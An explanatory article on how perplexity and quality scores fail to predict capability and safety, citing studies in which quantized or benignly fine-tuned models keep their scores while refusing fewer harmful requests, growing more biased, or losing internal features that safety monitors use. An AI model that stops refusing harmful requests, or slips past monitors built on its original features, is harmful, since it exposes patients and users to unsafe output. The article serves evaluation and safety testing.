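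To compare the fluency of two summarisers, a developer has to score both sets of summaries with the same model, because changing the scoring model changes the scale. The scoring model divides all the text with its own tokenizer, so the summarisers' tokenizers don't matter. *Ask a Local* (2025) describes a method for finding hallucinations that scores the words of a generated answer with several models and looks at where the scores differ. To make the scores comparable, the researchers first rescaled each model's values so that those for the words of the question had the same average and spread. They left out up to five tokens at the start of the question, where perplexity is often high because the models have little context.

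A low perplexity under another model shows that a text is predictable. Fluent text usually is, but so is text that repeats itself. A predictable text can also be false. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" is an ordinary sentence, and if it is false, a model that scores it without access to the patient's record can't detect the error.

Some researchers also use perplexity as a measure of a model's confidence. The hallucination detector in *The Illusion of Progress* computed it from the probabilities that a model gave to its own answers. Kotti and colleagues instead measured perplexity on files that human programmers had written, and found it low for Java and high for shell scripts, which are short programs for controlling a computer. The models therefore predict human-written Java more easily, but these measurements don't show whether they are also more confident, or more often right,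 when they write Java themselves.

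## Does lower perplexity mean a more capable model?

A developer can measure a language model's perplexity as often as needed during training, without writing any test questions. Many researchers therefore use perplexity to compare many designs and keep the one with the lowest value, on the assumption that it is the most capable. The evidence supports this assumption when all the models have the same training data, but the evidence is much weaker for other comparisons, including most of those a hospital would make.

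### Models trained on the same text

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for perplexity in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They argue that if models are trained on the same data and have equal perplexity, they have equal capabilities, whether they reached that perplexity through larger size, longer training or better design.

Lourie and colleagues rely mainly on earlier studies for this, but they also checked it on an old design question. Language models contain layers that rescale the numbers passing through them, either before or after each main processing step, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues trained about 1,500 small models with the two designs and plotted accuracy against log-loss on several easy tests, including a set of school science questions. Both designs fell on the same curve, so the team could compare them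 by log-loss alone, and "before" again did better. The largest of these models had 134 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the check gives little evidence about harder tasks.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same data, tokenizer and design. They tested the models on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly performed alike if their losses matched. On eight of the tasks, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.95 or stronger, meaning that scores almost always rose as loss fell.

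The other four tasks were two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On these, the models did no better than chance until their log-loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9. A model whose perplexity fell from 12 to 10 would have predicted text better but still scored at chance on the exam questions. The threshold of 9 applies only to this tokenizer and training text.

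*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested what changes the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. It plotted the two losses against each other for over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Some came from transformers, the design behind most current language models, and others from Mamba models, which have a quite different design. Changing the model's size or training settings hardly moved the curve, changing the design or tokenizer moved it only a little, and changing the training data moved it a lot.

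The table shows some of their models, each with about 420 million parameters, after training on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is the transformer. Lower is better in both results columns.

| Training data | Design | Log-loss on general text | Log-loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile UC | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
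| The Pile UC | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two designs get similar results when trained on the same data. The models trained on The Pile predict general text best, while those trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, are clearly better at predicting the right answers. More than half of that advantage comes from the exam questions in MMLU, probably because educational pages resemble them. Choosing among all six models by perplexity would therefore lead to one trained on The Pile, which is worse at exams.

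The last column measures loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy, so two models can match on it even when neither can do the task. For example, one Mamba model never did better than chance on a harder set of science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the expected curve.

### What the 39% figure means

*Small-Scale Experiments* also cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably as models grow, which seems to contradict its main claim. The figure comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which reanalyzed data from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). That earlier paper had found a regular relation between a model's loss and its average score over many tasks, but had left predicting individual tasks to future work.

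The 2025 paper looked at 46 of these tasks individually. On 18 of them (39%), scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On some of the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others, they stayed flat and then jumped, varied erratically, or showed no trend.

The 39% is therefore the share of tasks with a smooth, predictable trend, and lower loss can help on other tasks too. On some tasks, scores jump suddenly as loss falls, and a developer can't predict the jump from small models. A trend can also be missed because the models tested were too similar in loss. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with a narrow range of losses, but did among models with a wider range. The 39% also comes from one set of models and tests, so the share could be quite different for others.

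The two findings are mostly compatible, because models with equal loss can have equal ability even if ability doesn't rise steadily as loss falls. Suppose scores on some task peak at a perplexity of 10 and then decline as perplexity falls further. Two models with a perplexity of 8 would get the same score, as the 2026 paper claims, and both would do worse than a model with a perplexity of 10. Tasks with erratic scores are harder to reconcile with the claim, since models with nearly the same loss can get quite different results.

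How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. Predicting what a large model will be able to do requires a smooth curve, but Lourie and colleagues argue that one isn't needed to choose between two designs, because the better design reaches any given loss with less compute and gains whatever abilities come with that loss.

### When the training data differ

When models have different training data, which one has the lower perplexity can depend on the test text. The 2025 paper used CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. Among models with equal perplexity on text from C4, those trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA. Among models with equal perplexity on computer code, those trained on C4 did better. RedPajama contains a lot of code, which would explain this. Models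 trained on it predict code well, but that doesn't help them answer questions in a conversation.

Even small changes in the data can weaken the link. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) further trained many versions of Llama 3 8B on scientific abstracts, news or YouTube comments. For some versions, they replaced words in the training text with synonyms or broader terms, such as "trainer" or "instructor" for "coach". They compared each of these with a version trained on the original sentences, measuring the gain in perplexity and the gain in accuracy on seven classification tasks.

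The correlation between gains in perplexity and gains in accuracy was 0.38 when a language model had chosen the replacement words and 0.30 when they came from a dictionary. The first correlation means that perplexity gains account for about 14% of the variation in accuracy gains, and the second could be due to chance. Some versions improved in perplexity but got worse at the tasks, and others did the opposite. Iyer and Shani also trained every version on each task before testing it, which may have hidden part of the relationship.

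A hospital buying a summariser is usually comparing finished models from different companies, trained on different and mostly secret data. The strongest evidence linking lower perplexity to greater capability doesn't apply to that comparison.

### A few decisive words among thousands

Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in a patient's record have little to do with whether a summary of it will be right. Suppose that ten tokens in a record of 10,000 depend on something many pages earlier, such as the grade of a heart valve's narrowing. One model finds the earlier passage and gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.9. Another model fails to find it and gives them 0.01. If the models do equally well on the other 9,990 tokens, their log-losses differ by

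10 × ln(0.9/0.01)/10,000 = 0.0045

If the first model has a perplexity of 6.00, the second has 6.03. The second model could make up the difference by predicting ordinary phrases very slightly better.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, found that this happens with real models. They measured how well three models built to read very long texts predicted 50 books, in stretches of 76,000 tokens. Then they gave the models a list of 3,200 people and their cats' names, and asked for the name of one person's cat. They also had the models answer questions about long stories and summarize meetings.

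| Model | Log-loss on books | Perplexity | Cat names found | Story questions (F1) | Meeting summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YARN | 1.878 | 6.5 | 6.5% | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| LongLoRA | 2.002 | 7.4 | 48.5% | 18.4 | 21.5 |
| Yi | 2.069 | 7.9 | 38.0% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

(The paper labels the first column "perplexity", but its formula gives the log-loss. The perplexities here are the exponentials of those values.)

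YARN had the lowest perplexity on the books but found the right cat only 13 times in 200 tries. LongLoRA did best on all three tasks. Yi's perplexity isn't strictly comparable because it uses a different tokenizer, but YARN and LongLoRA are both versions of Llama 2, so theirs can be compared. Three models are too few to establish the paper's conclusion that perplexity and long-text ability are unrelated, but they show that a model can have the lowest perplexity and still almost always fail to find a fact.

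Hu and colleagues suspected that the models were predicting most words from the text just before them. To test this, they measured the original Llama 2 on the same books, giving it only the previous 4,000 tokens. Its log-loss was 1.935, better than two of the three long-text models. The comparison favoured Llama 2 somewhat, because the researchers used overlapping chunks for it and separate chunks for the other models. Still, Llama 2 predicted the books about as well as the long-text models did, without access to most of the text.

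*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) discusses a remedy that Fang and colleagues proposed in 2025. They blamed the averaging in perplexity but still scored a model by its probabilities. Their score, LongPPL, compares the model's predictions given a long and a short stretch of preceding text to find the tokens that depend on distant information, and then counts mainly those. LongPPL is meant for long texts and may not help with short ones. In a comparison of ways to have a model write out its reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and only about 0.6 for LongPPL.

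It can be hard to tell which tokens cause a difference in perplexity, even in a short text. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) gave four open models pairs of prompts that differed in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The decisive words, such as "himself" in this example, had more influence on the difference in perplexity than any others, but in tests of this kind they explained at most about half of it. The rest came from other tokens, including the full stop at the end. Some of that may be reasonable, since an odd word can change what a reader expects next. But a lower perplexity for the correct sentence doesn't prove that the model used the grammar.

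### How confidence changes the score

A model's perplexity also depends on how much probability it puts on its answers, apart from how many it gets right. Veličković and colleagues show this with a simplified model that chooses between two answers. It is right on a share a of the questions, and it always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − g, which is its confidence. When it is right, the correct answer has probability 1 − g. When it is wrong, the correct answer has only the remaining probability, g. The average loss is therefore

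log-loss = −a log(1 − g) − (1 − a) log g

The table gives the result for four such models, using natural logarithms.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 1.84 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.93 | 2.53 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.65 |

The model in the second row gets more questions right than the one in the first, but its perplexity is higher. At 99% confidence, each wrong answer adds 4.61 to the total loss, compared with 1.20 at 70% confidence. To match the first model's log-loss of 0.61 while staying 99% confident, the second model would have to be right about 87% of the time. If it were 100% confident, a single wrong answer would make its loss infinite.

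Too little confidence also raises perplexity. The model in the third row is right 90% of the time but assigns its answers a probability of only 60%, so it has a higher perplexity than the model in the last row, which makes twice as many mistakes. A developer could lower an underconfident model's perplexity by making it more confident, even if it also became less accurate.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the hospital uses the model. For any given accuracy, log-loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals its accuracy. If a doctor sees only the answers, the model with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence is better than the one with 70% accuracy. But if software uses the probabilities to decide which answers a person should check, the more accurate model is a poor choice, and its high perplexity is a useful warning, because the model would mark every answer as nearly certain when a fifth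 of them are wrong.

### A string that the model can't copy

Veličković and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions a model must fail on some inputs while its perplexity on them stays very low. In their task, the model sees a string of zeros and ones and a stop symbol, and then has to copy the string.

The proof covers transformers that generate text from left to right and encode token order in one of the usual ways. It assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token and that the software never lets a probability reach zero. It also assumes that, for some infinitely long string, the model can correctly copy an opening stretch of any length with confidence that never falls below a fixed level.

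Suppose one bit of a very long string is changed. A 2025 theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that when two inputs to such a model end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their symbols, the model gives nearly the same probabilities for both. One changed bit is a smaller fraction of a longer string, falling from 1% of a hundred bits to 0.0001% of a million. Once the string is long enough, the change no longer affects what the model writes, so it reproduces the original string and gets the changed bit wrong.

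This mistake barely changes the average loss. If the string has 100,000 bits and the model gives the correct value of the changed bit a probability of one in a million, that bit adds 13.8 to the total loss but only 0.00014 to the average. If the model is almost certain of the other bits, its perplexity is still about 1.0001, close to the best possible value, even though the copy is wrong.

The researchers checked this with a small transformer trained only on copying and with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the chance of correctly copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results followed the same trend but were noisy, partly because it sometimes ended its answer early.

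The theorem doesn't give a length at which a particular commercial model will start to fail, and no real model can copy strings of unlimited length. It also concerns exact copying, where one wrong symbol counts as a failure. This standard is reasonable for a drug dose or a patient's identification number, though strict for an essay.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

To find out how often choosing a model by perplexity gives the wrong one in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on another simple task, parity, which is to determine whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. They trained it for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They measured each checkpoint's log-perplexity and score on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

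On the familiar lengths, perplexity predicted the score very well, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and the score. On the longer strings, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to get better scores. The checkpoint with the best score on long strings had one of the worst perplexities. It was also one of the most confident, which fits the formula, since a mistake raises perplexity more when the model is confident.

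The researchers chose parity because the rule is simple but transformers have trouble applying it to longer strings, so a correlation this bad may be unusual. But developers are most likely to rely on perplexity where correct answers are hard to obtain, which is often the case for new kinds of input. For example, a hospital might want to know how well a model trained on short clinic letters works on a twenty-year patient record. In the parity experiment, the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity on the longer strings would have been the wrong choice.

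### Likely text can be bad text

Perplexity is an unreliable measure of the quality of generated text because the most predictable text is often not the best. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which has a perplexity of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. But the coin typically produces about 60 heads and 40 tails, and a sequence with that mix has a higher perplexity of about 1.96.

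The text to which a language model assigns the highest probability is not always the best text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) compared ways of choosing each next token. Searching for the most probable continuation produced predictable, repetitive text. Nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most probable tokens, produced better text, even though that text had a lower overall probability.

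Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found the same problem in more recent models. They tested several ways of making a model write about a chosen subject, such as carrots, or of stopping it from writing toxic text. Some of these methods, known as activation steering, change the numbers inside the model while it writes. Researchers commonly check that such methods haven't spoiled the writing by measuring its perplexity under another model. These are some examples from the paper:

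| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| A simple, correct passage about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a story about a young rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The repetitive text has the lowest perplexity because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. The question at the bottom is good English, but it has higher perplexity because it is short, which gives the scoring model little context, and because carrots don't usually make sounds.

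Across 48 combinations of models and methods, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. A judge model rated the fluency, and its ratings agreed fairly well with people's. A simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. This measure probably worked well because the bad texts were mostly repetitive, and it would not detect a text with varied vocabulary and bad grammar.

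Perplexity can contain information about fluency even when the rank correlation between them is zero, because the effects can cancel out if repetitive text scores very low and garbled text scores very high. An unusually low or high value may still be a reason to read the text. Macocco and colleagues think that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models, and object mainly to using it to judge single pieces of writing.

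### What compression can hide

Perplexity can fail to show a loss of ability even when a developer compares versions of the same model. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested this on financial tasks by compressing Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of quantization and two kinds of pruning, which removes some of the model's weights. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, accuracy on four sets of questions, most of which require calculations from financial reports, and F1 on classification tasks such as judging whether a sentence is good or bad news.

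| Version | Perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant (quantized) | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ (quantized) | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ (quantized) | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN (quantized) | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT (pruned) | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda (pruned) | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Ranking the six compressed versions by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by classification score. The two rankings differ for numerical questions, where GPTQ has the second-best perplexity but only the fourth-best score. GPTQ did worse than AWQ on all four sets of numerical questions, including FinQA, where it got 36.9% right compared with AWQ's 45.8%.

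Perplexity still ordered 13 of the 15 pairs correctly for numerical questions, and one of the two exceptions is a difference of only 0.4 points. Much like ROUGE, it was reliable only for large differences. GPTQ may also have had an advantage on this text, because it uses sample text to decide how to adjust the weights, and both that sample and the text for measuring perplexity came from Wikipedia.

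The more serious problem is that one number can't show which abilities a model has lost. Wanda's version lost 19 points on classification and 41 on numerical questions. GPTQ's perplexity rose by less than 4% and its classification score hardly changed, but its FinQA score fell 7 points from the original's 44. A hospital that compressed a model to run on its own computers could see a similarly small rise in perplexity, find that the model still sorted letters correctly, and not notice that it had become worse at calculating doses.

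### When perplexity is a sound guide

Perplexity is most reliable when a developer is choosing between designs or training settings and can hold the training data fixed. The test text should resemble what the model will handle in use, and if the tokenizers differ, the developer should compare bits per byte. Lourie and colleagues suggest first running a check that takes little compute, in which the developer tests some of the models on a few tasks they can already partly do and plots accuracy against loss. If models of both designs fall on one curve, the developer can compare the rest by loss alone. The developer has to repeat the check whenever the training data change.

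A large rise in perplexity after compression, such as from 7 to 18, is a good reason to reject the compressed model without further tests. If the rise is small, such as from 7.2 to 7.5, that alone doesn't justify accepting the model, and the hospital should compare the original and compressed models on each kind of task it needs, scoring calculations separately.

For long records, the hospital could adapt the test with the cats' names. It could place a known fact, such as an invented allergy, at different points in test records and count how often the model finds it. This takes more work than measuring perplexity, but it also works with commercial models that return only text.

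## Can a model keep its scores and become less safe?

A hospital that compresses a model, or trains it further on its own notes, no longer has the same model that the developer tested for safety. Repeating the safety tests takes time and expertise. Comparing a few quality scores from before and after the change is much easier, and if the scores have hardly moved, the hospital may assume that the model is as safe as before. It could then miss a drop in the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

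### A harmful model with almost the same perplexity

A short derivation shows that perplexity can't rule out harmful output. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) gave the argument for image generators in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, and it also works for text.

Take a model q that never writes anything harmful and a source h that writes only harmful text. Build a third model, m, that chooses between them at the start of each text, using h with probability e and q otherwise. The probability that m gives to any text x is

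m(x) = (1 − e) × q(x) + e × h(x).

The second term can't be negative, so m(x) is at least (1 − e) × q(x). Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

−ln m(x) ≤ −ln q(x) − ln(1 − e).

For a text of T tokens, dividing by T gives the log-loss. The log-loss of m is therefore higher than that of q by at most

−ln(1 − e)/T.

With e = 0.01 and T = 1,000, this is about 0.00001. If q has a perplexity of 10, m has a perplexity of at most 10.0001, even though one in every hundred texts it writes is harmful. A hospital that used m to write a thousand summaries a day would get about ten harmful ones each day.

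Theis and colleagues used a more extreme example, a mixture that draws from the bad source 99% of the time. This adds at most ln 100, or 4.61, to the total loss. On a text of 1,000 tokens, that would raise a perplexity of 10 to no more than 10.05.

The bound is this small because m selects only once per text. If it selected again at every token, the extra loss could be as large as −ln(1 − e) per token, and the perplexity could reach 10.1. A developer could easily attribute even that small change to another cause.

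The derivation proves that low perplexity on ordinary text can't rule out rare harmful output, but it doesn't show that real models behave like m, and even m might be harmless in some uses. Theis and colleagues point out that when such a mixture receives an input, the weight on each source depends on how well that source predicts the input. If h produces only abuse, it gives a patient's record a far lower probability than q does, so given the record, m would almost never continue with h. The danger remains if h predicts records as well as q and differs only in what it writes next, for example by naming the wrong drug in the summary.

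A model can also be harmless and score badly. For example, a program that only repeats stored, harmless texts would have very high perplexity on new text.

### Compressed models that stop refusing

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests after compression. He compared 51 versions of six open models, of which six were baselines and 45 were quantized in eight formats. He scored their quality with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a measure of coherence. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), truthfulness and bias.

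Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improved, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A developer who checked only quality would probably approve such a version. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell slightly too far. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

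| Model | Format | BERTScore | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
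| *Mistral 7B (near miss)* | *Q2_K* | *−2.1* | *−11.4* |

For each model, Kadadekar also calculated how the quality scores correlated with the safety results across its versions. The correlation between ROUGE-L and refusal was positive in three models and negative in three. Each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. These mixed signs are weaker evidence than they look, because each correlation covers only a handful of versions, and two unrelated measures would also give mixed signs in six models about 97% of the time. But they count against a strong, consistent link that a developer could rely on.

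It is uncertain how much refusal rates fell. Kadadekar counted refusals with a program that recognises typical phrases and with a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, and for one version the two counts differed by 65 points. The figures in the table seem to come from the phrase-matching program, since some are larger than the biggest changes in the judge model's counts, which were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. Versions that refused less also tended to vary the wording of their refusals more, so the program may have missed some. By the judge model's counts, Q3_K_S changed by at most 8.2 points, which would put it below the 10-point threshold.

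A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that using the second judge's labels changed none of the ten classifications. But no person checked the labels, and the two judges could make the same mistakes. The study also has a single author, covers no model larger than about 7 billion parameters, and tests only single prompts in English.

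In the four mildest quantization formats, which use roughly 4 to 8 bits per weight, none of the 22 versions was a hidden danger, and the refusal rate measured by the judge never changed by more than 2.7 points. The number of bits can't fully explain this, because AWQ and GPTQ also used 4 bits here and seven of their 11 versions were hidden dangers. A hospital therefore can't tell from a "4-bit" label on a download page whether a model still refuses.

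Quantizing Qwen 2.5 1.5B with either AWQ or GPTQ damaged both its quality and its safety, so a quality check would have caught the problem.

### The same accuracy from different answers

Accuracy can stay nearly the same after compression while many individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared original and quantized models question by question and counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With six kinds of quantization on seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, but flips often affected 5% or more of the answers, and as many as 13.6%. Only one method, which stored weights at 8 bits, produced almost no flips.

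Nearly as many answers improve as get worse after quantization, even though a four-option test has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. On the MMLU exam questions, Llama 2 70B's average margin was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantization shifts the probabilities slightly, and a small shift is more likely to reverse a narrow margin, so wrong answers change more often than right ones.

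For example, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose the model had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. About 30 right answers would become wrong, and about 53 wrong answers would change. If a third of those 53 changed to the right option, the model would gain 18 right answers. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers had switched between right and wrong and another 35 had changed from one wrong option to another.

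Later work supports the link between flips and uncertainty. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that in one model, 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the format, came from the 16% of test questions on which the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7. With one 4-bit format, 11 of the 18,125 answers that the original had given with at least 90% confidence also changed. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports similar results for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One changed 2.68% of its decisions while its overall score fell by only 0.34 points.

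*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) starts from the idea that if compression mainly changes the answers a model is unsure about, then a disagreement between the original and the compressed copy may indicate which answers a person should check.

Flips don't necessarily make a model more dangerous. If the hospital's questions closely resemble the benchmark's, the compressed model will make about as many mistakes as the original, and Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may then be enough. Flips matter more if the hospital has studied the original's mistakes. Suppose its doctors know that the original confuses two drugs and always check for that error. The compressed model may get those drugs right but confuse two others, which the doctors wouldn't know to check.

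Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. If compression doubles the probability of one token and halves that of another, their product stays the same, and so does the perplexity. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the compressed model's probabilities have moved from the original's. Changes at different tokens can't cancel out in this measure because it is never negative at any token.

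### Bias after compression

*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) was among the first detailed studies of safety in compressed language models. At the time, developers mostly judged a compression method by whether it preserved perplexity. Xu and colleagues tested seven methods on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They found that quantization largely preserved the models' bias, toxicity and task performance, while pruning changed them much more at the same degree of compression.

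The reassuring result for quantization was based on averages. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) examined individual responses from 50 quantized versions of ten models. Even when a model's overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of its responses had switched between biased and unbiased.

The 21% comes from a set of conversations graded by a judge model, Llama Guard 3. On some tests, only about half of the changes it flagged were real, so Hua and colleagues treat those tests' rates as upper limits. But on two tests with fixed options, which need no judge, 13% to 14% of responses also switched.

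An average can also stay the same while bias rises for some groups and falls for others. Across all the quantized versions, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1% and those about men rose by 1.6%. For the versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, the fall was 10.3% and the rise was 7%. The bias study found that larger models were no more stable than smaller ones, although Dutta and colleagues had found fewer flips in larger models. Both studies found far fewer changes with the gentlest 8-bit method than with 4-bit methods. In the bias study, 8-bit quantization significantly changed 2% of the overall scores, while the 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%.

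Pruning can have a larger effect. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three models questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might describe an old man and a young man booking a taxi and ask which of them struggled with the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. They measured how often each model chose the stereotype instead. Random guessing would do so a third of the time. They then used the pruning method Wanda to remove half of the weights, and later 70%.

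| Model and measure | Original | Half removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B** | | | |
| Perplexity | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 |
| Stereotyped answers | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| **Phi-3.5 mini** | | | |
| Perplexity | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 |
| Stereotyped answers | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | | | |
| Perplexity | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 |
| Stereotyped answers | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |

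With half the weights removed, Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotyped answers rose by 84%. The other two models had much larger increases in perplexity and no increase in bias. A developer who used perplexity to choose the least damaged of the three would have picked the only one that had become more biased. With 70% of the weights removed, all three models had worse perplexity and more bias than the originals, so the rise in perplexity would have been a correct warning.

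Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights most active in ordinary text and removes others that help the model detect when it lacks information. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why pruning at 50% didn't have the same effect on the other two models.

Compression can also change a model's internal workings without raising its perplexity. Some researchers study or monitor models through features, which are patterns of internal activity that a separate program has learned to pick out. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) quantized Gemma 2 2B to 7 bits. Its perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of its active features no longer closely followed their original pattern. Duan didn't test whether the model behaved less safely, but a monitor that uses the original model's features to detect bad behaviour may not work on the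 compressed one.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeTune* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain no harmful examples, so that the model complies with requests it previously declined. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on harmless medical questions and answers, then tested its accuracy on medical questions, the test would not show this change. Seth and colleagues add that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage, because it isn't present in the model as first released.

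*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that after harmless training, Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, lost 5.3 points of accuracy on a reasoning benchmark, while its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 53 points. A model that had become worse at everything would probably have lost much more accuracy.

The models also seem to keep their ability to recognise a harmful request. *DataShield* (2026) examined the internal activity of models before and after harmless fine-tuning, and found that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate, but the models had become more likely to comply. A test that asked a model to label requests as harmful or harmless might therefore show no problem.

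The effect of medical training on safety varies between models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. Overall, medical training did not significantly improve safety. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. A hospital therefore can't assume that medical training has made a model safer.

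Fine-tuning can also improve quality and safety together. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept the most accurate version of each. They then gave these versions 1,840 unsafe requests and used Llama Guard 3 to count harmful answers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
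|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.7% | 35.8% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 44.4% | 76.8% | 6.8% | 7.0% |

Accuracy rose in all four models, but harmful answers fell sharply in one and rose slightly or hardly changed in the others. The model with the sharp fall had by far the most harmful answers to begin with, so it had the most room to improve. In general, the models became less safe in the first one or two passes through the training data and then recovered. The researchers don't know why. If this pattern is common, two developers who use the same data could reach opposite conclusions about safety because one stopped training earlier.

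*RefusalGuard* (2026) found a clearer loss of safety after training on the same mathematics problems. Refusals weakened substantially in both models tested, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows an increase in harmful answers of less than 2 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

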